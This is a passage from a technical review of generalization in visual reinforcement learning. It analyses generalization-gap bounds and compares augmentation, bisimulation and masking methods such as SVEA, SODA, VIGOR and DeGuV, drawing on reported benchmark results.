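| Different dynamics | λζ Σₜ γᵗ (νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1) | Zero |
| Different starting state | λε Σₜ γᵗ νᵗ | Zero |
| Different features | L_r L_π ϱ (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) | Remains |
| Size of the policy and number of episodes | O(L_J K √(m/n)) | Remains |
| Chance in the sampled episodes | O(r_max √(log(1/δ)/n)) | Remains |

In the first two rows, ζ is the largest difference between the next states that the two environments produce from the same state and action, and ε is the largest difference between their starting states. The factor ν limits how much a difference between two states can grow in one step, and λ converts a difference in states into a difference in reward. Both ζ and ε are zero under a visual shift.

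The last two rows concern sampling error. Here n is the number of training episodes, m is the number of policy parameters, K is the limit on their overall size, and L_J limits how strongly the return depends on them. The largest possible reward is r_max. The whole bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and O(·) omits constant factors.

The sampling terms are unlikely to be informative for large networks. With a million parameters and 500 episodes, √(m/n) is about 45 before it is multiplied by L_J and K. In addition, Lyu and colleagues derived the bound for on-policy learning, in which the agent trains on episodes from its current policy, while CURL and DrQ reuse old experience. Neither limitation affects the visual term, which concerns the expected returns of one fixed policy, however it was trained.

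### Measurements on six agents

To test whether real agents fit the theory, Lyu and colleagues trained DrQ, CURL, SODA, SVEA, PIE-G and PAD for 500,000 steps each. PIE-G uses an encoder pretrained on photographs. PAD keeps adjusting its encoder during the test, so its results are not zero-shot. The agents had similar sample efficiency and final performance in training.

For each agent, Lyu and colleagues recorded episodes in the training scene, then replaced the colors or backgrounds while keeping the recorded states. They measured how much the features and the policy's chosen action changed. They repeated this over 100 episodes and five random seeds.

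DrQ's features and actions usually deviated the most. CURL and PAD mostly deviated less than DrQ but more than SODA and SVEA. PIE-G's deviations were also small on most tasks. On the walking and finger-spinning tasks, DrQ's deviations were large at almost every step, so a few unusual poses can't explain its high average. Agents with larger deviations generally had lower returns in new scenes, even though the agents performed similarly in training.

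Lyu and colleagues also compared how strongly DrQ's and PIE-G's actions respond to their features. They sampled pairs of different states from walking episodes and divided the change in action by the change in features. With easy video backgrounds, the largest ratio was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G. Their formula uses squared distances. If that formula is correct, the ratios without squaring are about 4.9 and 2.8, so DrQ's is larger either way.

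Any finite sample of pairs with different features has a steepest slope, even if the policy has sudden jumps elsewhere. Finding one is therefore not evidence that the policies meet the smoothness assumption, although the paper treats it as such. The measured slope shows only that L_π is at least that large.

The walker-stand task shows why the slope matters. With hard colors and hard videos, DrQ's features changed less than PIE-G's and SVEA's, but its actions changed more. With easy videos, DrQ's features and actions both changed less than SVEA's, and its return was higher (873 compared with 795). The change in actions matched the ranking of returns better than the change in features did, and Lyu and colleagues recommend using the change in actions to compare different agents.

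### Small deviation is sufficient, not necessary

An upper bound doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the gap "can only be small if" the representation deviation is small. Leaving aside the other terms, the gap can't exceed 10 when the visual term is 10, but it may still be anywhere from 0 to 500 when that term is 500.

Suppose one of an encoder's 50 features records the color of the floor, and the policy network gives that feature zero weight. Repainting the floor could change the feature by any amount without changing the agent's actions. The representation deviation could therefore be large even though the generalization gap would be zero.

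Feature distances also depend on each encoder's arbitrary scale. Multiplying all of an encoder's outputs by 10 and dividing the policy network's first-layer weights by 10 leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. But ϱ becomes ten times as large and L_π a tenth as large, so their product stays the same. Comparing ϱ alone can therefore rank two agents differently even though they behave identically. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that PIE-G and DrQ have different feature spaces, which makes their deviations hard to compare.

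The paper describes ϱ as the only factor in the bound that a designer can control, but training can also make the policy less sensitive to its features, as the paper later suggests.

### When one error leads to another

A more serious problem with the visual term is that Lyu and colleagues derive it by comparing the rewards for the original and altered actions in the same state s_t at every step. In a real test, one different action may lead the agent to a different state, and the difference can grow over later steps. Their measurements also leave out this drift, because they replay recorded states.

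Suppose a robot's reward depends only on its current speed. A wrong action now can slow the robot and reduce its later rewards, but it has no effect on the current reward. L_r is therefore 0, and so is the visual term, no matter how far the features move. Taken literally, the bound would mean that no visual shift could lower the expected return, even one that led the robot to choose wrong actions.

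The paper's own assumptions are enough to add the missing drift. Let dₜ be the distance between the states in the training and test runs after t steps, with the same starting state and the same random events. If the next state can change by at most L_t per unit of change in the action, then

dₜ₊₁ ≤ νdₜ + L_t L_π ϱ, so dₜ ≤ L_t L_π ϱ (νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1).

This has the same form as the bound's term for different dynamics, with L_t L_π ϱ in place of ζ. If ν is 1.05 and the altered features add at most 0.001 to the distance between the two runs at each step, the runs can be 2.6 apart after 100 steps. A small enough representation deviation still guarantees a small gap over an episode of fixed length, but the deviation may have to be tiny. The guarantee also requires smooth dynamics, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt event such as a fall can violate this requirement.

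An example shows how much drift can matter. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each correct action and makes no errors in training. With γ = 0.99, its discounted training return over an endless episode is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. In a new scene, it has a 1% chance of error at each step while it is on course. The table shows its average discounted return and the undiscounted sum of rewards over 1,000 steps for three possible consequences of an error.

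| Consequence of an error | Discounted return, out of 100 | Return over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the reward for that step | 99 | 990 |
| Also loses the next 50 rewards, on average, while recovering | 74 | 671 |
| Loses that reward and all later ones | 49.7 | 99 |

In the last row, the agent earns the reward at step t only if it has made t + 1 correct choices in a row, counting from step 0. The discounted return is therefore

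Σₜ 0.99ᵗ × 0.99ᵗ⁺¹ = 0.99/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 49.7.

If we compared actions only along the training path, we would predict a discounted loss of 1 in every row, which is correct in the first row but far too small in the last. The plain sum of rewards, which the Control Suite uses, falls even further, from 1,000 to 99, because it gives full weight to rewards late in the episode, when the agent has probably already failed.

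### An exact account of the loss

The performance difference lemma gives the exact difference in return between two policies in one environment, including the effects of drift. Let V_train(s) be the expected discounted return from latent state s if the agent follows π_train. Let Q_train(s, a) be the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows π_train. The advantage A_train(s, a) = Q_train(s, a) − V_train(s) is negative when the action is worse than the training policy's usual behavior. The lemma is

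J(π_train) − J(π_eval) = −E[ Σₜ γᵗ A_train(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the average is over the states and actions that occur in the test, under π_eval.

The proof takes only a few lines. On average, the advantage at step t equals

r(sₜ, aₜ) + γV_train(sₜ₊₁) − V_train(sₜ).

When we add up the discounted advantages, the value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. What remains is the test return minus V_train(s₀), and the average of V_train(s₀) is the training return. (For episodes of fixed length without discounting, the same proof works with γ = 1 if the values also depend on the number of steps left.)

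In the first row of the table, an error has an advantage of −1, because the agent loses one reward and then continues normally. It has a 1% chance of error at every step, so the total loss is 0.01 × 1 × 100 = 1. In the last row, an error has an advantage of −100, because it forfeits the whole future return. The agent can make this error only while it is still on course, which has probability 0.99ᵗ at step t. The loss is

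Σₜ 0.99ᵗ × 0.99ᵗ × 0.01 × 100 = 1/0.0199 ≈ 50.3,

which leaves 49.7, as in the table.

The lemma accounts for drift because it averages over the states the agent visits in the test, and because the advantage includes the later consequences of each action. It also shows why even the average change in action is an imperfect guide to lost return. The same change in a motor command might be harmless while a walker's foot is in the air but cause a fall as the foot lands.

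Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, also treat training and test behavior as two policies in one environment. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in any state, which measures how much probability moves from some actions to others. Let A_max be the largest absolute advantage. Sun and colleagues state that the loss is at most

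2γA_max α² / (1 − γ)².

This formula fails when α is small. Suppose an error loses only one reward, as in the first row, but its probability is 0.1% instead of 1%. Then α = 0.001 and A_max = 1, so the formula limits the loss to 0.02, but the actual loss is 0.1. The performance difference lemma gives a valid limit proportional to α instead of α². The training policy's average advantage is zero in every state, and moving a share α of its probability to other actions can change that average by at most 2αA_max. The total loss is therefore at most 2αA_max/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in this example.

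Sun and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence that the step from features to actions matters, and the error in the formula doesn't undermine that evidence. They started with an agent whose encoder and critic trained on both ordinary and heavily altered images. It averaged 733 across five Control Suite tasks with hard video backgrounds. They then added a penalty for differences between the policy's action distributions on the two versions of an image, and the average rose to 819. On the walking task, the return rose from 673 to 812. The penalty's gradient updates only the policy network, not the encoder. The penalty could still affect the features indirectly, because a different policy collects different experience, but its direct effect is to make the agent act more consistently when the features change.

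## Training on heavily altered images

An agent that trains in one scene gets no evidence about how to respond to a red floor. Strong augmentation manufactures some. It changes the colors or textures of stored images and trains the agent to value actions in the altered image as it does in the original. The condition has the same form as DrQ's,

Q(o, a) = Q(τ(o, ν), a),

but DrQ's alteration moves the picture a few pixels, while τ can change every pixel. The random settings ν determine which change the agent gets.

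Strong augmentation adds an inductive bias, the designer's assumption that alterations such as recoloring an image don't affect the value of an action. The stored data can't support this assumption, because every reward and next observation comes from the training scene. The assumption can be false if, for example, a robot earns reward for picking up the red cube and leaving the blue one, since recoloring the image can then change which action is right.

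An alteration can also destroy information. Suppose it makes two poses look identical, and the same action is worth 10 in one and 90 in the other. If both poses are equally common, the critic's best single estimate is 50, and its mean squared error can't fall below 1,600 however long training lasts. *PQDA* (Zhou, Wu and Tan) attributes poor generalization partly to alterations that don't distinguish the foreground from the background.

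Hansen and colleagues justify the approach by treating a new scene as another alteration with unknown settings. Generalization should improve if the training settings cover a wide enough range to include the new scene's with high probability. Whether they do depends on the scenes in which people use the agent, and the network still has to learn to satisfy the condition.

### Random convolution and random overlay

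Random convolution passes the image through one convolutional layer with random weights. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of the old pixels around it. This changes the colors and fine textures but keeps most outlines. The same weights apply everywhere in the image, so two patches that looked the same before still look the same afterwards, and a plain floor stays plain.

Random overlay, which Hansen and Wang introduced, blends the image with an unrelated photograph ε:

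τ(o) = (1 − α)o + αε.

They set the blending weight α to 0.5 and draw the photographs from Places, a collection of 1.8 million pictures of scenes. If the robot is 100 brightness levels lighter than the wall behind it, the blend halves that difference to 50 and adds the photograph's detail. Unlike convolution, an overlay can give two identical patches of floor different colors.

### Why ordinary agents struggle with them

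The simplest way to use these alterations is to apply them wherever SAC or DrQ would use a stored image. Doing this with random convolution can lower the agent's return. On the walking task with easy video backgrounds, Hansen and Wang's SAC agent scored 169 after training on convolved images and 606 after training with crops alone. SODA, which uses the same convolution differently, scored 635. On the robot pushing task, convolution reduced SAC's return in the training scene from 14.5 to 0.2.

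Variety in the images evidently makes the learning problem itself harder, so the poor results can't be due only to augmentations that wrongly treat altered images as equivalent to the originals. Hansen and Wang also trained SAC directly in scenes with random colors, where the rendering ensures that the latent state and the right action are unchanged. On the Control Suite tasks, this agent too either failed or leveled off at a poor return.

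Hansen and colleagues trace the difficulty to two problems. The first is noise in the critic's targets. DrQ's target for a stored step includes the critic's estimate for an altered copy of the next image. The estimates for two copies might be 40 and 44 after small shifts, but 10 and 74 after random convolution. Both pairs average 42, but with a reward of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.99 and one copy per target, the second pair gives a target of either 10.4 or 73.8 for the same stored step. The policy adds to the noise because it also picks the next action from the altered image.

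Averaging K independent copies divides the variance by K, but each copy adds computation. When Hansen and colleagues used more copies, DrQ with random convolution learned in fewer steps, but it needed about six times as much computing time to match their own method, SVEA.

The second problem is over-regularization. Augmentation keeps a network from overfitting, but early in training an agent can barely fit its data at all. When the critic can't reduce its error on the altered images, those images dominate the gradient and also worsen its estimates for unaltered images. The slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the targets then ends up with the same errors. Hansen and colleagues compared the Q-values of fully trained DrQ agents before and after altering the images. Convolution and overlay changed the Q-values a great deal, and even the small shifts used throughout training changed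 them slightly.

An agent that learns only from altered images also never trains on the unaltered images it acts on in the training scene. This can lower its performance there even as its performance in new scenes improves. On the robot reaching task, adding convolution to DrQ lowered the success rate in training from 1.00 to 0.59 but raised it in new scenes from 0.60 to 0.77. On the moving-mark task, the rate fell from 1.00 to 0.60 in training and rose from 0.69 to 0.89 in new scenes. On both tasks, choosing the agent with the higher training score would have meant choosing the one that did worse in new scenes. On the pushing task, though, convolution lowered both rates, to 0.13 in training and 0.12 in new scenes.

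### SODA

SODA keeps the altered images out of reinforcement learning entirely. SAC trains the encoder, critic and policy on plain images, meaning images with at most a small crop or shift. After every second SAC update, SODA makes a separate update that brings the encoder's outputs for plain and altered images closer together:

1. The agent draws 256 stored observations and makes a heavily altered copy of each.
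2. The encoder and a small extra network turn each altered copy into 100 numbers, and a second small network uses these to predict the corresponding numbers for the plain image. Call the prediction ẑ.
3. A slowly updated copy of the encoder and the first extra network processes the plain image and produces the target z*.
4. Gradient descent reduces the consistency loss, the squared distance between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1:

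‖ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z*/‖z*‖‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. The loss is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite directions. CURL's loss also compares two versions of an image, but it needs other observations as negatives and SODA's doesn't. An encoder that gave every image the same features would therefore have a perfect consistency loss. SAC's loss works against that, because the critic and policy need features that distinguish one pose from another.

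The separation improves training. On the walking and standing tasks, Hansen and Wang tried convolution in SAC's updates only, in the consistency update only, and in both. The agent learned fastest and reached the highest return with convolution in the consistency update only.

However, the consistency loss applies to the output of the extra networks, which can discard a feature that changes with color even if the policy relies on it, so the policy may still act differently on the two images. In robot pushing, SODA with convolution trained stably but generalized poorly. It earned 14.4 in the training scene, about the same as SAC's 14.5, but only 1.4 with random colors, where plain SAC earned 7.2. With overlay, SODA earned 21.3 in training, 18.0 with random colors and 13.9 with video backgrounds. It's unclear from the experiment whether the convolution agent failed because its policy used the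 wrong features or because convolution prepared it poorly for these scenes, which also had new lighting, textures and camera positions.

### SVEA

SVEA lets the critic learn from altered images but protects its targets. The target y for a stored step comes from the plain next image, and the critic then learns to predict it from both versions of the current image:

L = ½[Q(o, a) − y]² + ½[Q(τ(o, ν), a) − y]².

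Suppose the target y is 42, and the critic estimates 40 from the plain image and 10 from the altered one. The squared errors are 4 and 1,024, so the altered image still has most of the influence on this update. But it pulls the estimate toward a target that doesn't depend on the random alteration, and plain images always make up half the batch. The policy trains only on plain images, and its gradient doesn't reach the encoder.

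Each part of this design addresses one of the two diagnoses, but the parts may not matter equally. On the walking task, two variants of SVEA that also used altered images in the critic's targets had higher training returns than SVEA. Noisy targets evidently didn't prevent learning on this task when plain images were also used. Plain targets mattered more in recolored scenes, where the variants scored about 160 points less than SVEA.

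SVEA's condition also doesn't ensure that the policy acts the same way on the plain and altered images. The encoder may give the two images different features as long as the critic assigns them the same value, and a policy trained only on the plain features may then choose different actions. Sun and colleagues addressed this by penalizing differences between the policy's actions on the two images, which raised returns with hard videos.

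### The alteration and the test

The next table shows how much the results depend on the alteration used in training. The scores for SAC and SODA come from Hansen and Wang, and those for DrQ and SVEA come from Hansen and colleagues. The means cover the same five Control Suite tasks as before, with five runs per agent.

| Agent | Strong alteration | Walking, easy videos | Five tasks, easy videos | Five tasks, hard colors |
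|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 606 | 521 | 568 |
| SAC | Convolution | 169 | 277 | – |
| SAC | Overlay | 718 | 743 | – |
| DrQ | None | 682 | 578 | 603 |
| SODA | Convolution | 635 | 583 | 850 |
| SODA | Overlay | 768 | 810 | 826 |
| SVEA | Convolution | 612 | 687 | 895 |
| SVEA | Overlay | 819 | 848 | 889 |

Convolution and overlay work about equally well with new colors, but overlay is far better with videos. On the walking task, SVEA scored 819 with overlay and 612 with convolution, which is below the 682 that DrQ scored without any strong alteration. Hansen and Wang suggest that convolution covers fewer kinds of variation, such as textures and local changes of color.

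However, training on altered images can help even when they look nothing like the test scene. Both methods performed well with a repainted floor after training on images of a walker blended with photographs. Variety in the alterations may matter more than resemblance to the test scene.

Naive training doesn't always fail. SAC with overlay averaged 743, compared with 687 for SVEA with convolution, so in these scenes the choice of alteration made more difference than the choice of method. No combination here solves the scenes with hard videos, where even SODA with overlay earned only 381 on the walking task.

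### Generated backgrounds

Overlays can only be as varied as the collection of photographs they come from. Lee and Hwang (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adaptive Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, replace the photographs with images from Stable Diffusion, a network that generates them by removing noise step by step. Their method, DGA2, estimates how strongly each pixel affects the critic's Q-value, keeps the influential pixels, and replaces the rest with the generated image. The agent first trains for 100,000 steps without this augmentation, because an untrained critic can't reliably estimate which pixels matter.

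DGA2 also adjusts how quickly the pictures change. Each picture starts from a noise pattern x, and after an episode in which the return rose, the method mixes in fresh noise z:

x_new = (x + vz) / √(v² + 1), with v = 12(R − R_prev)/(R_max − R_prev).

R is the latest return, R_prev is the one before it, and R_max is the best so far. If the return rises from 300 to 330 and the best is 600, then v is 1.2, and the new pattern is 0.64 times the old noise plus 0.77 times fresh noise. If the return doesn't rise, the pattern stays the same until it does. When the agent matches or beats its best return, DGA2 starts again from a new pattern.

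On five Control Suite tasks with hard videos, DGA2 raised SAC's mean return from 136 to 616, compared with 351 for overlay. When added to SVEA, DGA2 reached 705 and overlay 510. Lee and Hwang (2025) used three runs per agent. *Supplementary Material for “Diffusion Guided Adaptive Augmentation”* reports that DGA2 increased the average training time per episode from 20 to 40 seconds with SAC and from 22 to 55 seconds with DrQ, while overlay added almost no time. With hard colors, random convolution scored higher than DGA2, 852 to 834, which Lee and Hwang attribute to the similarity between convolved images and the test images.

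In their experiments, SVEA was less stable than its reputation suggests. SVEA agents trained with convolution averaged 439 on the standing task with hard colors, with a standard deviation of 328, while Hansen and colleagues had reported an average of 942 and a standard deviation of 26. A spread that wide across three runs suggests that some runs failed to learn. SVEA reduces the instability that convolution causes but doesn't reliably remove it.

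### Altered images in a world model

Agents such as TD-MPC2 plan with a learned model of their environment. They encode the current image, predict the features that would follow from various actions, and pick a promising sequence of actions. A distorted first encoding affects every later prediction. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) adapts strong augmentation to agents of this kind.

VIGOR splits each batch in half. One half gets small random shifts, and the other gets shifts and an overlaid photograph. Starting from either kind of image, the model must predict the features of the following images, and the targets always come from images with small shifts only. If d is the model's prediction function, z the encoding of the starting image and z⁺ the encoding of the shifted next image, the loss for the first step is

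‖d(z, a) − z⁺‖².

Later steps start from the model's own previous prediction, so any disturbance the model doesn't correct carries through the whole sequence. A second loss, adapted from SODA, directly aligns the encodings of plain and overlaid images. SVEA also uses plain targets with mixed inputs, but for Q-values instead of predicted features.

Park and colleagues tested agents on six Control Suite tasks under seven kinds of visual change, including colors, videos, lighting and camera position, and on four robot arm tasks from the Robosuite simulator. They used ten random seeds. The table gives mean returns in the changed scenes.

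| Agent | Control Suite | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

SRM, the strongest earlier method compared here, removes random frequency bands from its training images. VIGOR outperforms SRM by a small margin on the Control Suite and a larger one on the robot arm. With video backgrounds, a model-free agent trained on overlaid images did better than VIGOR.

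On two Control Suite tasks, training with a photograph overlaid on every image did worse than training with small shifts alone, reaching 62% of VIGOR's return in changed scenes compared with 83%. On two robot arm tasks, the overlays did better, reaching 79% compared with 47% for shifts alone.

Versions of VIGOR with convolution or frequency masking also did well on average, so Park and colleagues describe its robustness as independent of the choice of augmentation. Their separate results for new colors and video backgrounds only partly support this, because the convolution version held up under new colors but dropped sharply with video backgrounds, as SODA and SVEA do.

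### Noise in the features

The feature noise that Zelezetsky and colleagues tested leaves the images alone. Their method, latent-space perturbation, finds the directions v₁, v₂, … along which the features vary most in training, and the standard deviation σᵢ along each. While the policy trains, it receives

ẑ = z + Σᵢ pᵢσᵢεᵢvᵢ,

where each εᵢ is a random number from a standard normal distribution and pᵢ sets the strength. If the features have a standard deviation of 2 along the leading direction and p is 0.8, the noise there has a standard deviation of 1.6. In the version built on SAC, the noise affects only the policy's update, so the critic's targets stay clean, as in SVEA.

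The designer no longer has to list the changes in appearance that don't matter. The method instead assumes that new scenes will move the features mainly along directions that already vary in training. Those directions also carry information about the task, so too much noise should hide the latent state from the policy. In tests on a platform game, returns peaked at a noise strength of about 0.9 and fell beyond it.

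PPO with this noise finished ahead of plain PPO on all five Procgen games tested and had a smaller gap between training and test levels. On Heist, however, a self-supervised method called CTRL was clearly better. On a robot door-opening task, adding the noise raised SAC's average reward after about 520,000 steps from roughly 13 to 20. Training ran 9% slower and used 11.5% more graphics memory. The strength and timing of the noise differed from game to game, and Zelezetsky and colleagues report results for the best settings in each, so a designer who can't try several settings should expect smaller gains.

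### How much speed generalization costs

The apparent conflict in early work between learning quickly and generalizing well seems to come largely from naive training. The clearest evidence is a comparison of two SAC agents trained with the same image alteration, used in different ways. Lee and Hwang trained theirs on batches that combined plain and convolved images, and altered only the current image, much as SVEA does. Their agent averaged 652 on the five tasks with easy videos, compared with 277 for Hansen and Wang's, which learned from convolved images throughout. The two experiments used different code, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 375 points.

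Hansen and colleagues found a similar effect on learning speed. Across six alterations and five tasks, SVEA learned faster than DrQ with the same alteration in 27 of 30 cases. Because both methods used the alteration, this comparison doesn't show that strong augmentation leaves learning speed unaffected. The robot arm experiments are a fairer test because they compare SVEA with convolution to DrQ without it. SVEA learned about as fast as DrQ and matched its training success of 1.00 on reaching and on following a moving target. In new scenes, SVEA succeeded at rates of 0.89 and 0.96 on these tasks, against DrQ's 0.60 and 0.69. On pushing, SVEA's success rate was slightly lower than DrQ's in training (0.72 against 0.76) but much higher in new scenes (0.48 against 0.26).

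To test the conflict between fast learning and generalization where it is strongest, Park and colleagues stopped training after 100,000 updates, a tenth of their usual number. TD-MPC2 learned fastest, with a training score of about 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and VIGOR was close behind at about 0.78. In changed scenes, VIGOR scored highest and TD-MPC2 ranked in the middle.

Most of the conflict between fast learning and generalization disappears in terms of environment steps once plain images anchor the targets and make up part of each batch, but some remains in terms of computing time. VIGOR nearly matches TD-MPC2 at equal numbers of steps, but after equal time on the same graphics processor, its score was 0.37 lower at three and four hours and 0.12 lower after a day. Park and colleagues call this overhead modest. It probably is for a robot that collects experience slowly, since practice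 takes much longer than computation. In a fast simulator, where computation takes most of the time, training for generalization is still noticeably slower.

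## Masks, task-relevant features and pretrained encoders

Strong augmentation depends on the designer guessing which visual changes the agent will meet. To reduce that dependence, researchers have built other assumptions into their agents by tying features to rewards and dynamics, masking parts of the image, using an encoder pretrained on other images, or changing the network's architecture. Most of these agents also train on augmented images, so it is often hard to tell how much the new assumption contributes by itself.

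### Features tied to reward and dynamics

If two images lead to the same rewards whatever the agent does next, it has no reason to tell them apart. A bisimulation metric turns this idea into a distance between states:

d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = maxₐ [ |r(sᵢ, a) − r(sⱼ, a)| + γ W(P(· | sᵢ, a), P(· | sⱼ, a)) ].

W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance d between partners when the possible next states of sᵢ are paired with those of sⱼ so as to make that average as small as possible. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every action earns a reward of 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other. The states are 0.2 apart if both lead to the same next state, and 0.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.19 apart if their next states are always 1 apart.

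Applied to images, the same definition gives two images of the same latent state a distance of zero, whatever their backgrounds. To see why, let D be the largest distance between any two images of the same latent state. Two such images earn the same reward, and we can pair their possible next images so that both images in each pair show the same latent state. The Wasserstein distance is then at most D, so D ≤ γD, which is possible only if D is zero.

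Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder so that distances between its feature vectors match bisimulation distances. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), takes pairs of stored observations and adds roughly this loss to SAC's:

[ ‖φ(o₁) − φ(o₂)‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂₁, P̂₂) ]².

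Here φ is the encoder, r₁ and r₂ are the recorded rewards, and P̂₁ and P̂₂ are a learned model's predictions of the next features. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for Gaussian predictions. If the two feature vectors are 3 apart, the rewards differ by 0.2, and the predictions are 2 apart, the target distance is 0.2 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.18, so the update pulls the feature vectors closer.

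The exact bisimulation distance is defined for every pair of images, including pairs from different scenes, but DBC's loss uses only pairs from the replay buffer. If the floor was blue throughout training, no pair contains a red floor, so DBC's loss, like CURL's, does not determine how the encoder responds to red.

When the training backgrounds vary, CURL's loss can push apart two images of the same pose in front of different walls, while DBC's loss pulls them together. Zhang and colleagues tested DBC with moving shapes and natural videos behind the robot, and on a highway driving task where it learned to ignore clouds, weather and time of day. The encoder still has to extend what it learned to backgrounds it hasn't seen.

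The stored data also record only the action the agent took, so in practice the distance compares images under the agent's current policy. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, prove that this version of the distance is zero between two images of the same task state if the policy itself ignores the irrelevant features. An agent that still reacts to the wallpaper may act differently in the two images, and the wallpaper then affects the distance as if it were relevant to the task. Sparse rewards are also a problem, because until the agent earns some reward, an encoder that gives every image the same features satisfies the loss perfectly.

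Luo and colleagues compared five methods of this family with plain SAC and with DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and next features but uses no distance. They tested them on 20 tasks with state inputs and 14 with images, under many kinds of distraction. SAC and DeepMDP were strong baselines. One method, SimSR, did best on the state-based tasks, but mostly because it predicts its own next features and scales them to a fixed length. Luo and colleagues also trained an encoder on the distance loss alone and found that the loss did little to help it filter out distractions.

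A better estimate of the distance could still help. Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, write that an accurate, unbiased and scalable estimate had been hard to obtain for continuous states and actions. Their unbiased version improved on earlier ones in the Distracting Control Suite, even when data augmentation was also used.

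### Predicting sequences of rewards

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, argue that such methods go wrong by modeling how one observation follows another. If x stands for the background and other irrelevant factors, then

p(o′, r | o, a) = p(s′, r | s, a) · q(x′ | x),

so a model of the next observation also has to capture how the background changes. The exact bisimulation distance doesn't have this flaw, since it counts two next images as identical if they show the same latent state. But a learned model that predicts next features can easily pick up the background's motion.

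Given an observation o and a fixed sequence of actions, the CRESP method predicts only the distribution of the rewards that follow. Because the actions don't respond to later images, this distribution depends only on the latent state and the actions. The rewards still carry information about dynamics, since a pose that leads to a fall lowers the reward a few steps later.

A distribution over reward sequences r is hard to predict directly, so CRESP predicts its characteristic function, which consists of the averages of cos(ω·r) and sin(ω·r) for different weight vectors ω. Together, these averages determine the distribution. For example, if the next two rewards are 0.5 and 0.8 and ω is (1, 2), then ω·r is 2.1 and the training targets are cos 2.1 ≈ −0.50 and sin 2.1 ≈ 0.86. The encoder learns to extract the features required for this prediction.

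CRESP outperformed several earlier methods on Control Suite tasks with unseen distractions. A later version that uses a transformer for the prediction improved on it by 23.5% on average when the agents trained in several environments with changing colors. The prediction target ignores the background, but the encoder learns to predict it only from stored images, so the loss would be the same however the encoder responded to a new background. A guarantee about new scenes would require the encoder to predict the target correctly from images of those scenes too.

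### Hiding pixels with a learned mask

A mask M assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the agent sees the elementwise product M ⊙ o, where o is the observation. If the mask is zero over the background in a new scene, the background can't affect the action, however the rest of the network would have responded to it. The assumption is that the task depends on a small part of the image and that the agent can still find that part after the scene changes.

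Saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN) use the critic's own gradients to find task-relevant pixels. The agent computes how strongly each pixel affects the Q-value, keeps the most influential pixels, and trains the critic to give the masked image the same value as the full one. It also learns to predict the mask from the image. Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) note in *DeGuV* that SGQN is sensitive to the fraction of pixels the designer chooses to hide, which is usually between 95% and 98%. In an 84-by-84 frame, hiding 95% leaves about 353 pixels, and hiding 98% leaves about 141.

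SGQN needs no outside labels, but its mask reflects what the critic already uses. If the critic estimates the walker's pose partly from its shadow, the mask may keep the shadow. People could mark the important regions instead, as they do for the VisaRL method, but the results are mixed. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects scores on four Control Suite tasks. VisaRL averages 870 with hard colors, ahead of SGQN's 824, but 748 with easy videos, behind SGQN's 883.

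SAM-G gets its mask from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large pretrained network that outlines objects in photographs. The mask should hold up when the background changes, because SAM was trained on far more varied images than the agent. SAM doesn't identify which objects are relevant to reward, though, so the method also needs a way to select them. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that an object keeps its color, texture and lighting after segmentation, so even a perfect outline of a robot arm doesn't help if someone repaints the arm. SAM also adds computation during training and whenever the agent acts, which Pham and colleagues consider a drawback for robots.

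### Masks from depth

Pham and colleagues' method, DeGuV, computes the mask from a depth image, which records how far away each point is:

masked image = M(depth) ⊙ color image.

M is a small convolutional network that learns from the critic's loss. With an ideal depth sensor, repainting the floor or dimming the lights doesn't change any distances, so the mask stays the same in a recolored scene the agent has never seen. The DBC and CRESP losses can't guarantee this. In one example from a lifting task, DeGuV's mask revealed 16.08% of the image in both an easy and a hard test scene. MaDi, which learns its mask from the color image, revealed 76% in the easy scene and 54% in the hard one.

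The table gives average returns on two of the four robot arm tasks that Pham and colleagues took from the RL-ViGen benchmark. Each agent trained for a million frames, with three random seeds.

| Agent | Lift, training | Lift, hard scenes | Two-arm peg, training | Two-arm peg, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 242 | 0.2 | 288 | 177 |
| CURL | 126 | 14 | 315 | 186 |
| SGQN | 143 | 24 | 286 | 203 |
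| SVEA | 234 | 12 | 423 | 123 |
| MaDi | 365 | 23 | 356 | 225 |
| DeGuV | 444 | 227 | 381 | 372 |

On the two-arm task, SVEA had the highest training return of the six agents and the lowest return in the hard scenes. Over all four tasks, DeGuV kept 80% of its training return in the hard scenes, while no other agent kept more than 34%. DeGuV learned faster than the others on lifting and about as fast on the remaining tasks.

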